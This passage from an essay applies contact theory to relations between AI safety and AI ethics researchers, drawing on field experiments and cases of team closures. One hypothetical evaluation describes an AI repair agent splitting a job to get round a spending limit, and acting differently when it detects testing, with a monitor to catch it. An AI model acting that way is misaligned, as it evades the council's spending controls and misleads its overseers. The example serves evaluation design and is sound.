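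This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which worry about one risk reduces worry about another, but it doesn't settle the rest of the argument. A few headlines in a survey are far less exposure than years of news coverage. Newspapers also have limited space, even if their readers can worry about more than one risk, and a minister drafting a bill may have time for only one set of rules, whatever voters think.

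Research teams often compete for the same grants, so funding has to be considered separately from public concern. If a foundation has $10 million for AI research and moves $3 million of it from fairness to loss of control, ethics researchers lose $3 million, even if the public cares about fairness as much as before. But if a new donor gives safety research $3 million that would otherwise have gone to malaria nets, ethics researchers lose nothing. Finding out which case is more common would require tracing what donors would otherwise have funded, which surveys of public concern don't measure.

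Whether researchers believe the distraction argument may matter more for contact between the fields than whether it is true. An ethics researcher who thinks that every safety grant comes out of her field's budget will see a safety colleague as an opponent. A manager could publish the team's own budget in advance, so that she at least knows that her safety colleague's next hire doesn't mean one fewer for her.

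### One evaluation, designed twice

In a hypothetical case, a city council uses an AI agent to handle repair requests from its tenants. The agent reads their messages, decides which jobs are urgent and books contractors. It can spend up to £500 on a job without approval. The council asks a team of three safety researchers and three ethics researchers whether the agent is fit for use.

In the first design, the team writes two chapters, and each group can finish its own without the other. The safety researchers send the agent invented requests to see whether it splits a £900 job into two bookings to get round the limit, and whether it does so less often when it can tell it is being tested. The ethics researchers compare waiting times and interview tenants to find out whether those with limited English wait longer and how they can challenge a refusal.

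In the second design, the team answers one question: how strict should the council make the monitor that holds suspicious bookings until a person has checked them? A strict monitor catches more unauthorised spending but delays more genuine repairs. The team might produce figures like these, which are invented:

| Monitor setting | Unauthorised bookings caught | Genuine repairs delayed, tenants fluent in English | Genuine repairs delayed, tenants with limited English |
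|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 6% | 24% |
| Lenient | 80% | 3% | 8% |

Neither group can fill in this table alone. The safety researchers know how to provoke the agent into breaking the rules, but they need realistic test messages from the ethics researchers, who have spent weeks learning how tenants write. The ethics researchers can identify which tenants suffer from delays, but they need the safety researchers to run old requests through the monitor at both settings. Then they all have to decide whether catching another 15% of unauthorised bookings is worth leaving more tenants without heating, a trade-off nobody would have seen in full in the first design. Someone might suggest translating the messages before the monitor reads them, which could shorten the delays without missing more bookings.

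The first design resembles the mixing room. Going by Ghosh's results, it should cause little friction and barely change what the researchers think of each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would call it compartmentalised coexistence. The second design is closer to the conveyor belt, so the work should go more slowly at first, but attitudes should improve more by the end, especially among people who have never worked with anyone from the other field.

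The comparison with the factory has limits. Nearly all research is low-dependency work by Ghosh's measure, because researchers spend hours reading or writing code without anybody's help. In the second design they depend on each other from week to week rather than second to second, so both the friction and the benefit might be weaker than in the factory. Researchers may also have different doubts about each other than the factory workers did. A Hindu worker could see from a day's output that his Muslim teammate worked hard, but an ethics researcher may already know that her safety colleague works hard and still think he is working on the wrong problem. Since in-person contact has had small average effects even under good conditions, the difference between the two designs could be too small to notice in a team of six.

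The length of the project matters too. In Ghosh's model, the minority makes the extra effort only if the teams will stay together long enough to make it worthwhile. If the council wanted its answer in six weeks, the second design might produce all the early friction but little of the later benefit. Managers may also give up too soon. When Ghosh asked more than a hundred production supervisors at five firms about his experiment, they correctly predicted that mixing would have greater drawbacks in high-dependency tasks, but only about a quarter mentioned that these would fade as people kept working together.

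The second design guarantees cooperation but not a common goal. If one manager judges the safety researchers by how many unauthorised bookings they catch, and another judges the ethics researchers by how few tenants wait, the safety researchers will argue for the strict setting and the ethics researchers for the lenient one. They would then be opponents who can't avoid each other, and each group could hold up the other's work. A single manager could prevent this by judging all six researchers on whether the council could use their recommendation.

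### Where the two conditions are met

A mixed team meets both conditions when its members answer one question together and will succeed or fail together, as in the second design with a single manager. Rivalry over authorship probably doesn't prevent this, judging by the cricket league. A team that divides its report into chapters lacks cooperation. If some members want to improve a product and others think that nobody should sell it, the team has no common goal, and dividing the tasks differently won't change that.

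Adjacent teams usually share a goal only in the broad sense that both want AI to do less harm. That goal is too vague to guide their daily work, and the teams may be competing for the same vacancy, in which case they are closer to rivals than teammates. The employer could give them one joint task each quarter, such as checking whether a new safeguard against misuse also blocks harmless requests from particular groups of users, and set aside staff time that neither team can use for anything else.

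People who give separate talks in separate tracks at a shared venue have no joint task, and those who apply to the same funder may be direct competitors. A workshop could create a common goal and cooperation for an afternoon by giving pairs with one researcher from each field a flawed evaluation to repair. If the workshop also offered a grant that only such pairs could win, partners would have a reason to continue afterwards, although each pair would be competing with the others. The Indian cricketers also competed against other teams, and they still got on better with their teammates.

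## Support from employers, funders and peers

A grant open only to pairs made up of one AI safety researcher and one AI ethics researcher would show them that a funder wants the two fields to work together. This is an example of Allport's fourth condition, the support of authorities, which includes local custom as well as people in charge. A researcher's employer, funders and peers may disagree about such work. For example, her manager may praise a joint project that her friends think she should have refused.

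### What authorities are supposed to do

Thomas Pettigrew, a former student of Allport's, argued in a 1998 review that support from authorities establishes norms of acceptance. People begin to treat the other group well because others expect it of them, and some later change their attitudes to fit their behaviour. Rewards for the new behaviour make this change more likely.

Research organisations reward people mostly through their careers. An ethics researcher who spends a year on a joint project will probably publish less at FAccT that year. If her promotion panel counts only FAccT papers, cooperating puts her promotion at risk, and a sensible colleague would advise her against it. A manager can remove this risk by agreeing beforehand how the panel will count joint work. Managers can also make sure that hostility has consequences. If a team member keeps calling his colleagues' field a scam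 in meetings and the manager lets it pass, everyone learns that the team tolerates such remarks.

Pettigrew and Tropp suspect that institutional support may be especially important, but they warn against relying on it without the other conditions, because support for contact between competing or unequal groups can increase animosity. A director would run that risk by urging the safety and ethics teams to collaborate and then announcing that only one of them will keep its staff.

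### The condition without an experiment

Lowe describes experiments that randomly varied common goals, cooperation or equal status, but none that varied the support of authorities. Clochard's own ratings link stronger support to larger effects, but Clochard names only two experiments on any of the conditions, and neither concerns authorities.

*Stateways versus Folkways*, by Ditlmann, Paluck and Gomila, describes a survey experiment that comes close to testing the effect of an authority's support. It was set in Arizona, which ranked last among US states on an index of friendliness to immigrants. The researchers reminded some participants of the state's restrictive immigration laws, and also varied whether contact was positive or negative. They expected the most discrimination against Latinos when a bad encounter coincided with a reminder of the laws. Their project record, dated 2015, contains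 no results. Even a clear result would show only the effect of reminding people that authorities disapprove, which may differ from the effect of winning an authority's support.

The effect of support is hard to isolate, partly because an employer who lets researchers run a contact experiment has usually already approved of the contact. To vary support, researchers would need some directors to back their mixed teams publicly while others kept quiet. They would also need many participants. If contact improved attitudes by 0.08 SD with support and 0.04 SD without it, detecting that difference would take about 9,800 people in each arm by the formula used earlier. The total would be nearly as large as the number of authors Roytburg and Miller found in both fields combined.

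### Eight weeks in the Norwegian army

An army is a good place to test whether strong authority is enough to make contact work well. Finseraas and Kotsadam (2017), in *Does personal contact with ethnic minorities affect anti-immigrant sentiments?*, chose Norwegian boot camp partly for its "explicit, enforcing authority". Recruits wore uniform day and night, slept on the base and usually trained with their room-mates. The army also promoted equality among soldiers of the same rank.

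Finseraas and Kotsadam studied the effect of sharing a room with a soldier from an ethnic minority. Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth studied the effect on men of sharing a room with women in *Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?* (2021). Both studies took place in the same three battalions in 2014, so their participants were largely the same recruits, although Lowe treats them as two experiments.

Contact improved recruits' opinion of immigrants' work ethic by about 0.2 SD, but had no detectable effect on whether they thought immigrants should have the same right to social assistance as Norwegians. In a related army experiment, Finseraas, Hanson and colleagues (2019, *Trust, ethnic diversity, and personal contact*) found that close contact increased soldiers' trust towards an immigrant in a game, so the benefits were not confined to opinions of work ethic.

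Contact with women had larger effects at first. The table gives approximate percentages of men at the end of boot camp and shows how much of the difference remained six months later.

| Men's answers | All-male squads | Mixed squads | Difference after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed teams perform at least as well as single-sex teams | 52% | 66% | None detected |
| Men and women should share housework equally | 66% | 74% | Not asked |
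| "I am feminine" is not a completely wrong description of me | 63% | 77% | None detected |

Dahl and colleagues could not rule out modest lasting effects. They also found no sign that mixing harmed men's performance or satisfaction, as many policymakers had feared it would.

These experiments show that contact can have limited or temporary effects even when authority is strong. They don't measure the effect of authority, because recruits in every room served under the same officers. After boot camp, the army put the men in new squads, which no longer shared rooms, and let them leave the base in the evenings. The army still officially supported integration, but the men had lost the close contact. Dahl and colleagues conclude that contact probably has to continue for its effects to last. A laboratory that ran one eight-week joint project and then sent everyone back to separate teams might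 lose most of what it had gained.

Serving beside women did not change men's opinions about whether women could lead a troop (five to ten squads) or hold the highest commands. Most leaders at those levels were men, and Dahl and colleagues suggest that recruits may need contact with female leaders to change their minds. Likewise, working with junior ethics researchers might not persuade safety researchers that an ethics researcher could run the project.

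The army study also shows that support can weaken on its way down a hierarchy. Finseraas and Kotsadam meant to randomise rooms for the whole intake, but the procedure was not followed for about half of it, mainly, it seems, because battalion commanders did not explain its importance to the personnel officers who assigned the rooms. If this happens in an army, a research director's enthusiasm may well fail to reach the team leader who writes the appraisals.

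### Signs of support in a research organisation

Budgets and promotion criteria are better evidence of support than a director's speech about collaboration, which takes little effort. If the members of a two-year project have to ask for money every quarter, they have good reason to keep a second project going in their own field. One can check promotion criteria by asking whether anyone has been promoted mainly for joint work.

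Publication rights show whether support extends to unwelcome findings. A team should have a written rule on who can block a paper, on what grounds and by what date. Without one, each researcher must guess how much criticism the employer will accept, and safety and ethics researchers may guess differently.

Leaders also show support by using findings from both fields. A laboratory could check whether safety evidence and ethics evidence each changed at least one of its last five decisions about releasing a model. Kershaw, Rast and colleagues (2021) argue in *Battling ingroup bias with effective intergroup leadership* that the leader of a larger group has a key role in reducing conflict between two of its subgroups. In a laboratory with both safety and ethics researchers, that leader is the director above them, and the director's own background may make one side wary.

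Funders can require joint applications and put people from both fields on the panels that judge them. Safety researchers alone might struggle to judge the quality of an interview study, as might ethics researchers with a test for deception. The US National Science Foundation ran a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon from 2019 and opened a separate one on safe learning systems with the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2023. Both supported valuable work, but neither gave fairness and safety researchers much reason to apply together.

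### What happened to four teams

In late 2020, managers at Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying, and Google ended her employment that December. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and that its authors had not allowed enough time for internal review. In February 2021, Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, and accused her of breaking its security rules. Whichever account is right, other researchers had seen managers try to stop a critical paper after its authors had submitted it to a conference. With a clear rule on publication, both sides might still have disagreed, but they would have known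 what each was entitled to do.

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 redundancies, the newsletter *Platformer* reported. The team, which had helped product designers apply the company's written principles, had already shrunk from about 30 people to about seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the company, and said it was still investing in the subject.

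Safety teams have lost support as well. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

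The fourth case is a change in a government institute's remit. When Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in 2023, it listed societal impacts among the things it would evaluate. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its remit still included some social harms, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, alongside weapons and cyber-attacks. A joint project there on how criminals use AI could still have official support, but one on discrimination in hiring would now be hard to justify.

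None of the four was clearly a mixed team, so they can't show what happens to relations between the fields when support ends. They are also a biased sample, since journalists rarely report that a team still exists. Some work involving both fields has gone ahead. Google DeepMind published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* in April 2024, and the dozens of contributors included both ethicists and alignment researchers. IASEAI, whose conference draws both fields, met in 2025 and 2026. One long report and two conferences are modest evidence of sustained support.

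The four cases give researchers in both fields a reason to doubt promises. Someone who joins a mixed team may lose touch with the people who would help her find another job, so she might reasonably ask what happens if the employer closes the team. On the other hand, the closures could give the two fields a shared grievance. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher who each lost a team because of a product deadline have that experience in common, though nobody seems to have studied whether this brings them closer.

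### Approval from one's own field

An employer can protect a researcher's salary but not her reputation among her peers. Pettigrew describes a 1955 study of public housing in the United States that shows why peer approval matters. In desegregated projects, white tenants expected their neighbours to approve if they were friendly to Black residents. In segregated projects, they feared that other white people would shun them for it. Favourable racial attitudes developed among a third of the white tenants who only exchanged greetings with Black neighbours, half of those who had conversations and three quarters of those who interacted repeatedly. Tenants who were already more tolerant may have talked to their Black neighbours more. The researchers also concluded that contact and the social climate strengthen each other when they push in the same direction and tend to cancel out when they don't.

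Experimental evidence shows that people respond to what they believe their peers think. Lumen Learning's *Reducing Discrimination*, a psychology text, describes an experiment in which researchers led students to believe that others at their university did or did not share their racial views. The students then sat down in a hallway where a Black woman was already sitting. When they believed that others shared their views, prejudiced students sat farther from her and students low in prejudice sat closer.

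A manager might therefore run an anonymous survey asking researchers in each field whether they would respect a colleague who joined a mixed team. If most said yes, publishing the result could reassure people who had expected criticism. If most said no, publishing it could encourage hostile researchers, just as agreement encouraged the prejudiced students. The manager should decide what to do with a bad result before running the survey.

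Evidence of such pressure between safety and ethics researchers is anecdotal. Bristow and colleagues left their advisers unnamed because the subject was so sensitive, and a researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues avoided human studies for fear of colleagues' contempt. Neither example shows that anyone lost a job or a friend by working with the other field. After Google's dispute with its Ethical AI team, the organisers of FAccT suspended the company's sponsorship of their 2021 conference, and the scholar Luke Stark turned down a $60,000 grant from Google. They were protesting against an employer rather than safety researchers, but an ethics researcher who joined a mixed team at a company her field was boycotting could still face criticism, even if she got on well with her safety colleagues.

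Safety researchers may also face pressure. A friend might tell one of them that auditing a hiring program wastes her talent when humanity's survival is at stake. Nobody has measured how often people make either kind of remark, or whether it changes what researchers choose to work on.

### Which arrangements have enough support

A mixed team meets the condition if its money lasts as long as the project, joint work counts towards promotion, and its members can publish findings that embarrass their employer. The last requirement is hard to check until such a finding appears. The team fails the condition if a director praises it while its members' managers mark them down for the time they spend on it. It can also fail because only one group lacks support, for example when the employer guarantees the safety researchers' posts for three years but renews the ethics researchers' contracts every six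 months.

An employer with adjacent safety and ethics teams can support both fields without supporting contact between the teams. It can fund both generously and promote people from both, yet give nobody even an hour a week to work with the other team. A small protected budget for joint work would be better evidence of support for contact than a large separate budget for each team.

The organisers of a shared venue have little power over anyone's career, but they may influence peers' opinions more than an employer can. They could invite a respected researcher from each field to present a project the two had done together, including what they still disagreed about. A doctoral student in the audience would then know of at least one person in her own field who had worked with someone from the other field and kept the respect of colleagues.

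## Whether goodwill towards colleagues extends to their whole field

A researcher can come to respect a colleague from the other field and still think badly of that field. When a better attitude towards the people someone has met spreads to their whole group, psychologists call it generalisation. Contact theory depends on it, because Allport wanted to reduce prejudice against groups. Recent experiments have found less generalisation than older research suggested.

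### Knowledge, anxiety and empathy

Psychologists have mostly tested three explanations of how contact improves attitudes. People may learn facts about the other group, become less anxious about meeting its members, or develop empathy, which includes seeing a situation from another person's point of view. A safety researcher on a mixed team might learn that his ethics colleagues write code, stop expecting them to accuse him of working for billionaires, and understand why one of them still thinks about an applicant whom a faulty program rejected years ago.

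Early theorists thought contact reduced prejudice mainly by increasing people's knowledge of the other group. American reformers in the mid-20th century held "Brotherhood Dinners" every February so that people from different groups could discover how similar they were. Pettigrew and Tropp (2008), in *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, compared the three explanations using 54 studies. For each one, they estimated how strongly it was associated with contact, and how strongly it was associated with prejudice among people who had the same amount of contact. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the link between contact and prejudice that the explanation accounts for.

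| Explanation | Samples | Link with contact | Link with prejudice, contact held constant | Product | Share of the whole link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 17 | 0.22 | −0.08 | −0.02 | 6% |
| Anxiety | 60 | −0.29 | 0.31 | −0.09 | 31% |
| Empathy | 14 | 0.35 | −0.32 | −0.11 | 30% |

People with more contact knew more about the other group, but knowing more went with only slightly less prejudice. When Pettigrew and Tropp removed the most unusual samples, the share of the link between contact and lower prejudice that knowledge accounted for rose to about 15%, still less than the shares for anxiety and empathy. Those two shares overlap because less anxious people also tend to feel more empathy. In the nine samples that measured both, anxiety and empathy together accounted for roughly half of the link.

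These figures are correlations, so the causes could run the other way. Disliking a group may make someone nervous around its members. The comparison between the three explanations is also rough, because only one study tested them all.

Experiments offer some separate support for empathy. In a Florida experiment that Lowe describes, Broockman and Kalla sent canvassers to people's doors. Some canvassers talked about transgender people and asked residents to consider transgender people's point of view, while others talked about recycling. The conversations about transgender people raised tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 SD, and later experiments found about half as much. Broockman and Kalla also varied whether the canvasser was transgender. Lowe reanalysed their data and found that meeting a transgender canvasser added about 0.1 SD at the first follow-up and had no clear effect after that. What canvassers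 asked residents to think about therefore mattered more than whether the canvasser was transgender, although a few minutes on a doorstep is very little contact.

If the same holds for researchers, lunchtime talks on each field's methods would help a mixed team do its work but wouldn't much change how its members feel. The team might do better to have each person describe the AI failure that worries them most and how they came to worry about it. But knowledge could matter more here than in the studies of race and nationality, because what safety and ethics researchers believe partly defines the two groups.

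### From teammates to strangers

In their 2006 meta-analysis, Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that the effects of contact typically extend to the entire group. Most of their evidence came from surveys, in which this pattern could arise without any generalisation. A person who already likes a whole group will probably have more friends in it and also express warmer views of it.

Lowe avoided this problem by comparing different outcomes within the same randomised experiments. Effects on attitudes and behaviour towards the whole group were 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people met, such as how many friends a participant had in the other group. He calls the result suggestive. It comes from six experiments that varied only contact and six in which contact was part of a wider programme, and the two kinds of outcome may differ in ways other than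 whether they include the people met.

Of the outcomes behind his average effect of 0.08 SD, 85% already concerned the whole group, so the average doesn't need to be reduced further to account for the gap. If anything, the effect on relations with the people met is larger. Adding the gap to the average suggests an effect of very roughly 0.2 to 0.3 SD on how members of a mixed team treat one another, and under 0.1 SD on how they see the other field.

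The clearest example comes from amateur football in northern Iraq. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Mousa recruited 42 teams of Christians for two-month leagues. The Islamic State had driven these Christians from their homes, and many believed their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. Mousa added about three players to each team, all Muslims for a random half of the teams and all Christians for the rest.

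Within football, the Christians with Muslim teammates were 49 percentage points more likely to be training with Muslims six months after the league ended. They were also 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize, so some goodwill had spread beyond their teammates.

Mousa found no detectable change in the players' behaviour away from football. She invited all of them to a mixed dinner with dancing, and gave each an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes away by car. Players from mixed teams were no more likely to attend the dinner or use the voucher. They were also no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours, and no less inclined to blame Muslim civilians for what had happened to Christians. They did agree more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary, which raised an index of national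 unity by 0.43 SD. This abstract belief was apparently easier to change than their feelings about Muslim neighbours.

Part of the contrast may come from the measures. Voting for a prize takes little effort, while a trip to Mosul takes time and fuel and is probably somewhat frightening for someone who fled the Islamic State. Every Muslim player had been displaced too, so a Christian could reasonably conclude that his teammates were fellow victims and learn nothing about Muslims who had stayed in Mosul.

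To see how far goodwill spreads, Lowe recommends asking the same question about people at increasing distances. A laboratory could ask each safety researcher on a mixed team how willing he would be to share unpublished results with:

- an ethics researcher on his own team
- an ethics researcher elsewhere in the laboratory
- an ethics researcher he has never met, at a university
- an ethics researcher who has publicly criticised the laboratory.

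A manager who asked only about the first person could easily mistake a happy team for better relations between the fields.

### How much one colleague can show about a field

It isn't always a mistake to like three colleagues and keep one's opinion of their field. Suppose an ethics researcher rates safety researchers' openness to criticism from 0 to 100. She thinks the average for the field is about 40, give or take an SD of 5, and that individuals vary around the average with an SD of 15. She then works with n safety researchers who turn out to be d points more open than she expected. If they are a random sample of the field, her new estimate should be:

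new estimate = 40 + d × 5² ÷ (5² + 15² ÷ n)

A big surprise about a few colleagues justifies only a small change in her estimate for a field of thousands. With three colleagues who average 60, d is 20 and the fraction is 25 ÷ 100, so her estimate should rise from 40 to 45. With twelve such colleagues, it should rise to about 51.

She knows, though, that a mixed team is not a random sample of the field. If she assumed from the start that only unusually open safety researchers volunteer for such teams, and so expected her colleagues to score 60, meeting three who score 60 gives her no reason to revise her view of the field.

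People can also dismiss good evidence by treating a likeable member of another group as an exception, which psychologists call subtyping. Lowe points out that nobody knows how much of the failure to generalise comes from subtyping and how much from sensible caution about small samples. The difference matters to employers because meeting more people from the other field should satisfy a cautious researcher, but one who is subtyping can keep finding exceptions.

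Lowe and his colleagues ran an experiment in India to test whether meeting more members of another group helps. They randomly assigned some Hindus to work with the same Muslim for six days and others to work with a new one each day. Working with one person created stronger social and economic ties, but only those who met several people changed their beliefs about Muslims in general. Neither arrangement changed behaviour towards Muslims in general.

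A mixed team resembles the first arrangement, since its members spend a lot of time with the same few people. Rotating members every month would add variety, but the early friction in the West Bengal factory faded only because teams stayed together. A laboratory could instead keep the team stable and have it work for one day each month with a visitor from each field.

Generalisation isn't always desirable either. People often think members of another group are more alike than they are. In the example above, if the ethics researcher believed that safety researchers varied by an SD of only 5, three pleasant colleagues would raise her estimate to 55, and three unpleasant ones would lower it by the same amount. Contact might help her most by showing her how varied the field is, because she would then draw weaker conclusions from any one safety researcher, including the rude one she met online.

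### Typical and untypical colleagues

A colleague changes opinions of a field more when people regard her as typical of it. Lowe cites a study by Alrababa'h and colleagues, who encouraged British football fans to think of the player Mohamed Salah, a Muslim, as typical of Muslims. The results supported the idea that seeing someone as typical of a group helps goodwill towards that person spread to the group.

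Members of mixed teams may find it hard to seem typical of their field. Safety colleagues can easily get on with an ethics researcher who works for an AI company, likes programming and rarely criticises the industry in public, but they can also easily say that she isn't like the people at FAccT. Her old friends in ethics may think she has changed sides, and if so, they will give little weight to her good opinion of her safety colleagues.

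She would seem more typical of her field if she kept publishing at FAccT, took her colleagues to its sessions and defended the views most of the field holds. Some of those colleagues would also find her harder to get along with. If an employer hires only people with moderate views, the team may be pleasant but change nobody's mind about either field. Hiring more representative people increases the risk of bad encounters.

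### Three theories of what to do with group labels

Typicality matters only if colleagues think of each other as members of a field, and psychologists disagree about whether colleagues should. Three theories imply different approaches for a mixed team.

Marilynn Brewer and Norman Miller argued in 1984 that people should play down group labels during contact. If they deal with each other as individuals, they should lose the habit of judging people by category. A mixed team following this advice would introduce its members by name and task, assign work without regard to field and avoid asking for "the ethics view". A laboratory experiment by Samuel Gaertner and colleagues in 1989 gives this some support. They formed small groups of students, brought pairs of groups together and led some of the students to see themselves as separate individuals. Those students showed less bias than students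 who still thought in terms of two groups, but mainly because they had come to like their own former group less.

Many modern experiments follow Brewer and Miller's advice, because experimenters don't want participants to guess what they are studying. Lowe avoided drawing attention to caste in his cricket league. His players made friends and traded with men of other castes who had not been on their team, but he found no evidence of effects beyond the village's social network. The approach tends to fail in this way, with people coming to like Priya and Tom but never connecting them with ethics or safety. Ignoring the labels could also hurt the weaker group in a team that already treats one field's methods as normal.

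In 1986, Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown argued, by contrast, that group membership should stay visible during contact and that each group should be valued for what it contributes, so that people link a good experience to the group. A team following this advice would say openly who comes from which field and give each field a part that the other can't do, as in the second design for testing the council's repair agent. In 1996, Jan Pieter van Oudenhoven and colleagues had Dutch pupils work with a Turkish pupil. The Dutch pupils rated their partner about equally well whether or not the experimenters drew attention to his background, but they thought better of Turkish people in general when the experimenters had done so.

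Visible labels may make people more anxious, and anxiety is one of the main obstacles to better attitudes. They probably also help bad impressions spread to the whole field as easily as good ones. If a safety researcher behaves arrogantly in a meeting where everyone has just been reminded that he represents safety research, his colleagues may blame the field.

In a third theory, Gaertner and John Dovidio suggest adding an identity that includes both groups. A mixed team might call itself the evaluation group and share credit and blame. In the 1989 experiment, students who came to see the two groups as one also became less biased, by warming to people from the other group.

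The Indian youth camps that Lowe helped to run offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. Although having more teammates of the other religion seemed to backfire, attending a camp improved relations by 0.15 standard deviations for Hindus and 0.1 for Muslims compared with staying at home. The gains in friendships between the groups were still fully present a year later. Lowe and his colleagues found some evidence that lectures on an inclusive Indian identity had helped, but little evidence that singing and dancing together had.

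A shared identity can be too narrow. Loyalty to the evaluation group gives a safety researcher no reason to think better of ethics researchers outside it. A broader identity, such as people who think companies should test AI systems properly before selling them, would include strangers in both fields. A shared identity can also be too closely associated with one field. An ethics researcher who is told that everyone now works on "AI safety" may take this as a demand to join the other field.

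The theories partly suit different aims. A manager who only wants the project to go smoothly could follow Brewer and Miller or build a team identity, while one who wants the members to think better of each other's fields has more reason to follow Hewstone and Brown. Pettigrew proposed in 1998 that contact could use all three approaches in sequence, with people meeting first as individuals, then as members of their groups once they are at ease, and finally as members of one shared group. In a two-year project, that might mean not discussing the members' fields for the first month or two and then discussing them openly. Nobody seems to have tried this order with researchers.

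### When contact lowers the appetite for more

Better attitudes and greater willingness to mix don't always go together. In the version of the Lebanese experiment that Lowe reviewed, mixed classes reduced prejudice but also lowered attendance at an event about the other group's culture. The newer version, *Intergroup Contact, Empathy Education, and Refugee-Native Integration* (Mousa, Naumann and Scacco, 2025), no longer supports the finding that mixed classes reduced prejudice.

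The study's main sample was 887 Lebanese and Syrian young people, more than half of whom had no friend from the other group. They attended a weekly two-hour class in groups of about 11. Mixed classes had little effect on prejudice, though participants in them felt somewhat more able to deal with conflicts. About a month after the programme, the charity that ran it held dance performances celebrating each culture. Young people from mixed classes were 5 to 10 percentage points less likely to attend the other group's event, and the Lebanese accounted for the whole difference.

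Mousa and colleagues consider several explanations. Those who had the most contact before the programme were the least likely to attend, which fits the idea that participants already had as much contact as they wanted. But Lebanese participants in mixed classes were less likely to recommend the programme, which suggests that some of them didn't enjoy it, or felt their standing was under threat.

The researchers also taught half of the classes an empathy course instead of one on health. On its own, the empathy course modestly reduced prejudice, as one would expect from Pettigrew and Tropp's figures. Combined with mixed classes, it made the Lebanese participants' reactions worse. So an employer shouldn't assume that empathy training will fix a struggling mixed team, particularly if the larger group feels judged. The evidence is limited because the paper's charts use 90% confidence intervals,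 which make it easier for a result to appear significant than the usual 95%, and because most participants were about 12 years old.

A safety researcher who works with ethics colleagues every week may skip an ethics workshop because he has already heard the arguments, or because he is tired of them. An employer who counts attendance can't tell which reason applies without asking him.

### Bad encounters

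Organisers of contact experiments try to make the encounters pleasant, but nobody does this for ordinary office life. *Does negative contact undermine attempts to improve intergroup relations?* argues that bad encounters probably matter most outside the laboratory.

Nobody has counted how often safety and ethics researchers have bad encounters. Among other groups, good encounters seem to be more common than bad ones. In 2014, Sylvie Graf and colleagues reported that people in five central European countries described more positive than negative experiences with people from neighbouring nations. But in several surveys, how much good contact people reported was only weakly related to how much bad contact they reported. Members of a mixed team are therefore likely to have more good and more bad encounters than researchers who never meet.

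Bad encounters may also affect attitudes more than good ones do. *The Contact Caveat* (Barlow, Paolini and colleagues, 2012) found that negative contact predicted greater prejudice more strongly than positive contact predicted lower prejudice. Its first study covered attitudes towards Black Australians (1,476 participants), Muslim Australians (173) and asylum seekers (293), and the pattern appeared for all three. Like other surveys, it can't show how much of the link comes from prejudiced people remembering or provoking more unpleasant encounters.

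*Negativity bias in intergroup contact*, a later meta-analysis by Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues (2024), found the same imbalance: bad contact outweighs good, especially when people have the opportunity and the motivation to avoid the other group. A likely reason is that people who can stay away after a bad meeting never have the ordinary meetings that would correct the impression. This favours mixed teams over the other arrangements, because teammates who argue still have to work together the next day, whereas people who argue at a conference may not speak again for a year.

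A recent paper, *Differential effects of positive versus negative contact*, complicates the claim that bad contact has a stronger effect than good contact by separating whether contact is good or bad from how intense it is. In three small experiments, with 87, 169 and 78 participants, someone posing as a student from another group gave feedback of varying quality during a joint task. Making good contact better changed attitudes more than making bad contact worse. So a merely civil working relationship may be too weak to offset a quarrel, but one in which colleagues really help each other might be strong enough.

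More people see a public falling-out than a private one. Suppose an ethics researcher leaves a mixed team and posts that her safety colleagues buried her findings, and they reply that the findings were worthless. Everyone who reads the exchange knows which field each person belongs to. People who already expected such teams to fail will feel that they were right. Bad experiences also affect people most when they can avoid the other group, and most readers can easily avoid the other field afterwards. However, the effect on each reader may be slight, because they only read about the quarrel.

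### Predictions for a team and for the two fields

Members of a mixed team that works together for a year or more will probably come to like and trust one another somewhat more, and many will want to work together again. They should also become a little more willing to deal with people from the other field elsewhere in the same organisation, as the Iraqi players did with Muslims from other teams. Their opinion of the other field as a whole will probably change by less than 0.1 SD, and it may not change at all if they regard their colleagues as exceptions. The change should be larger if the team keeps its members' fields visible and its work succeeds. In Iraq, players from mixed teams that reached the final were more tolerant of Muslim strangers than other players, though Mousa found this in an analysis she had not planned in advance.

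A few mixed teams would barely affect relations between the fields. Suppose 20 laboratories each set up a team of six, and all 120 members become 0.08 SD warmer towards the other field. The average improvement across the 4,564 authors with two or more papers in Roytburg and Miller's data would be about 0.002 SD.

The figure might improve as colleagues hear about these friendships. Through what psychologists call extended contact, people can become friendlier to another group just by knowing that someone in their own group has a close friend in it. The evidence from field experiments is mixed. In the Nigerian communities that Lowe describes, attitudes improved even though most residents had not taken part directly in the programme. In Lebanon, Mousa and colleagues found no clear effect on the participants' parents.

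If each of the 120 researchers made ten colleagues 0.04 SD warmer, the average across the two fields would rise by about 0.013 SD. A public quarrel that made 2,000 people 0.05 SD colder would lower it by 0.022 SD, more than all 20 teams had gained. These figures are invented, but they suggest that relations between the two fields will depend more on what their members see in public than on how well a few teams get on in private.

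## Dislike of people and disagreement about risk

Relations between AI safety and AI ethics could improve because researchers come to like each other more or because they come to agree more. Contact theorists predict only that contact will make people like each other more. A critic could reply that liking and agreement can't be separated here, because researchers in the two fields dislike each other because of their disagreements.

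### An objection in four steps

The critic's argument runs like this:

1. Contact reduces hostility by correcting mistakes. Allport defined ethnic prejudice as antipathy based on a faulty and inflexible generalisation, and meeting people can reveal the fault.
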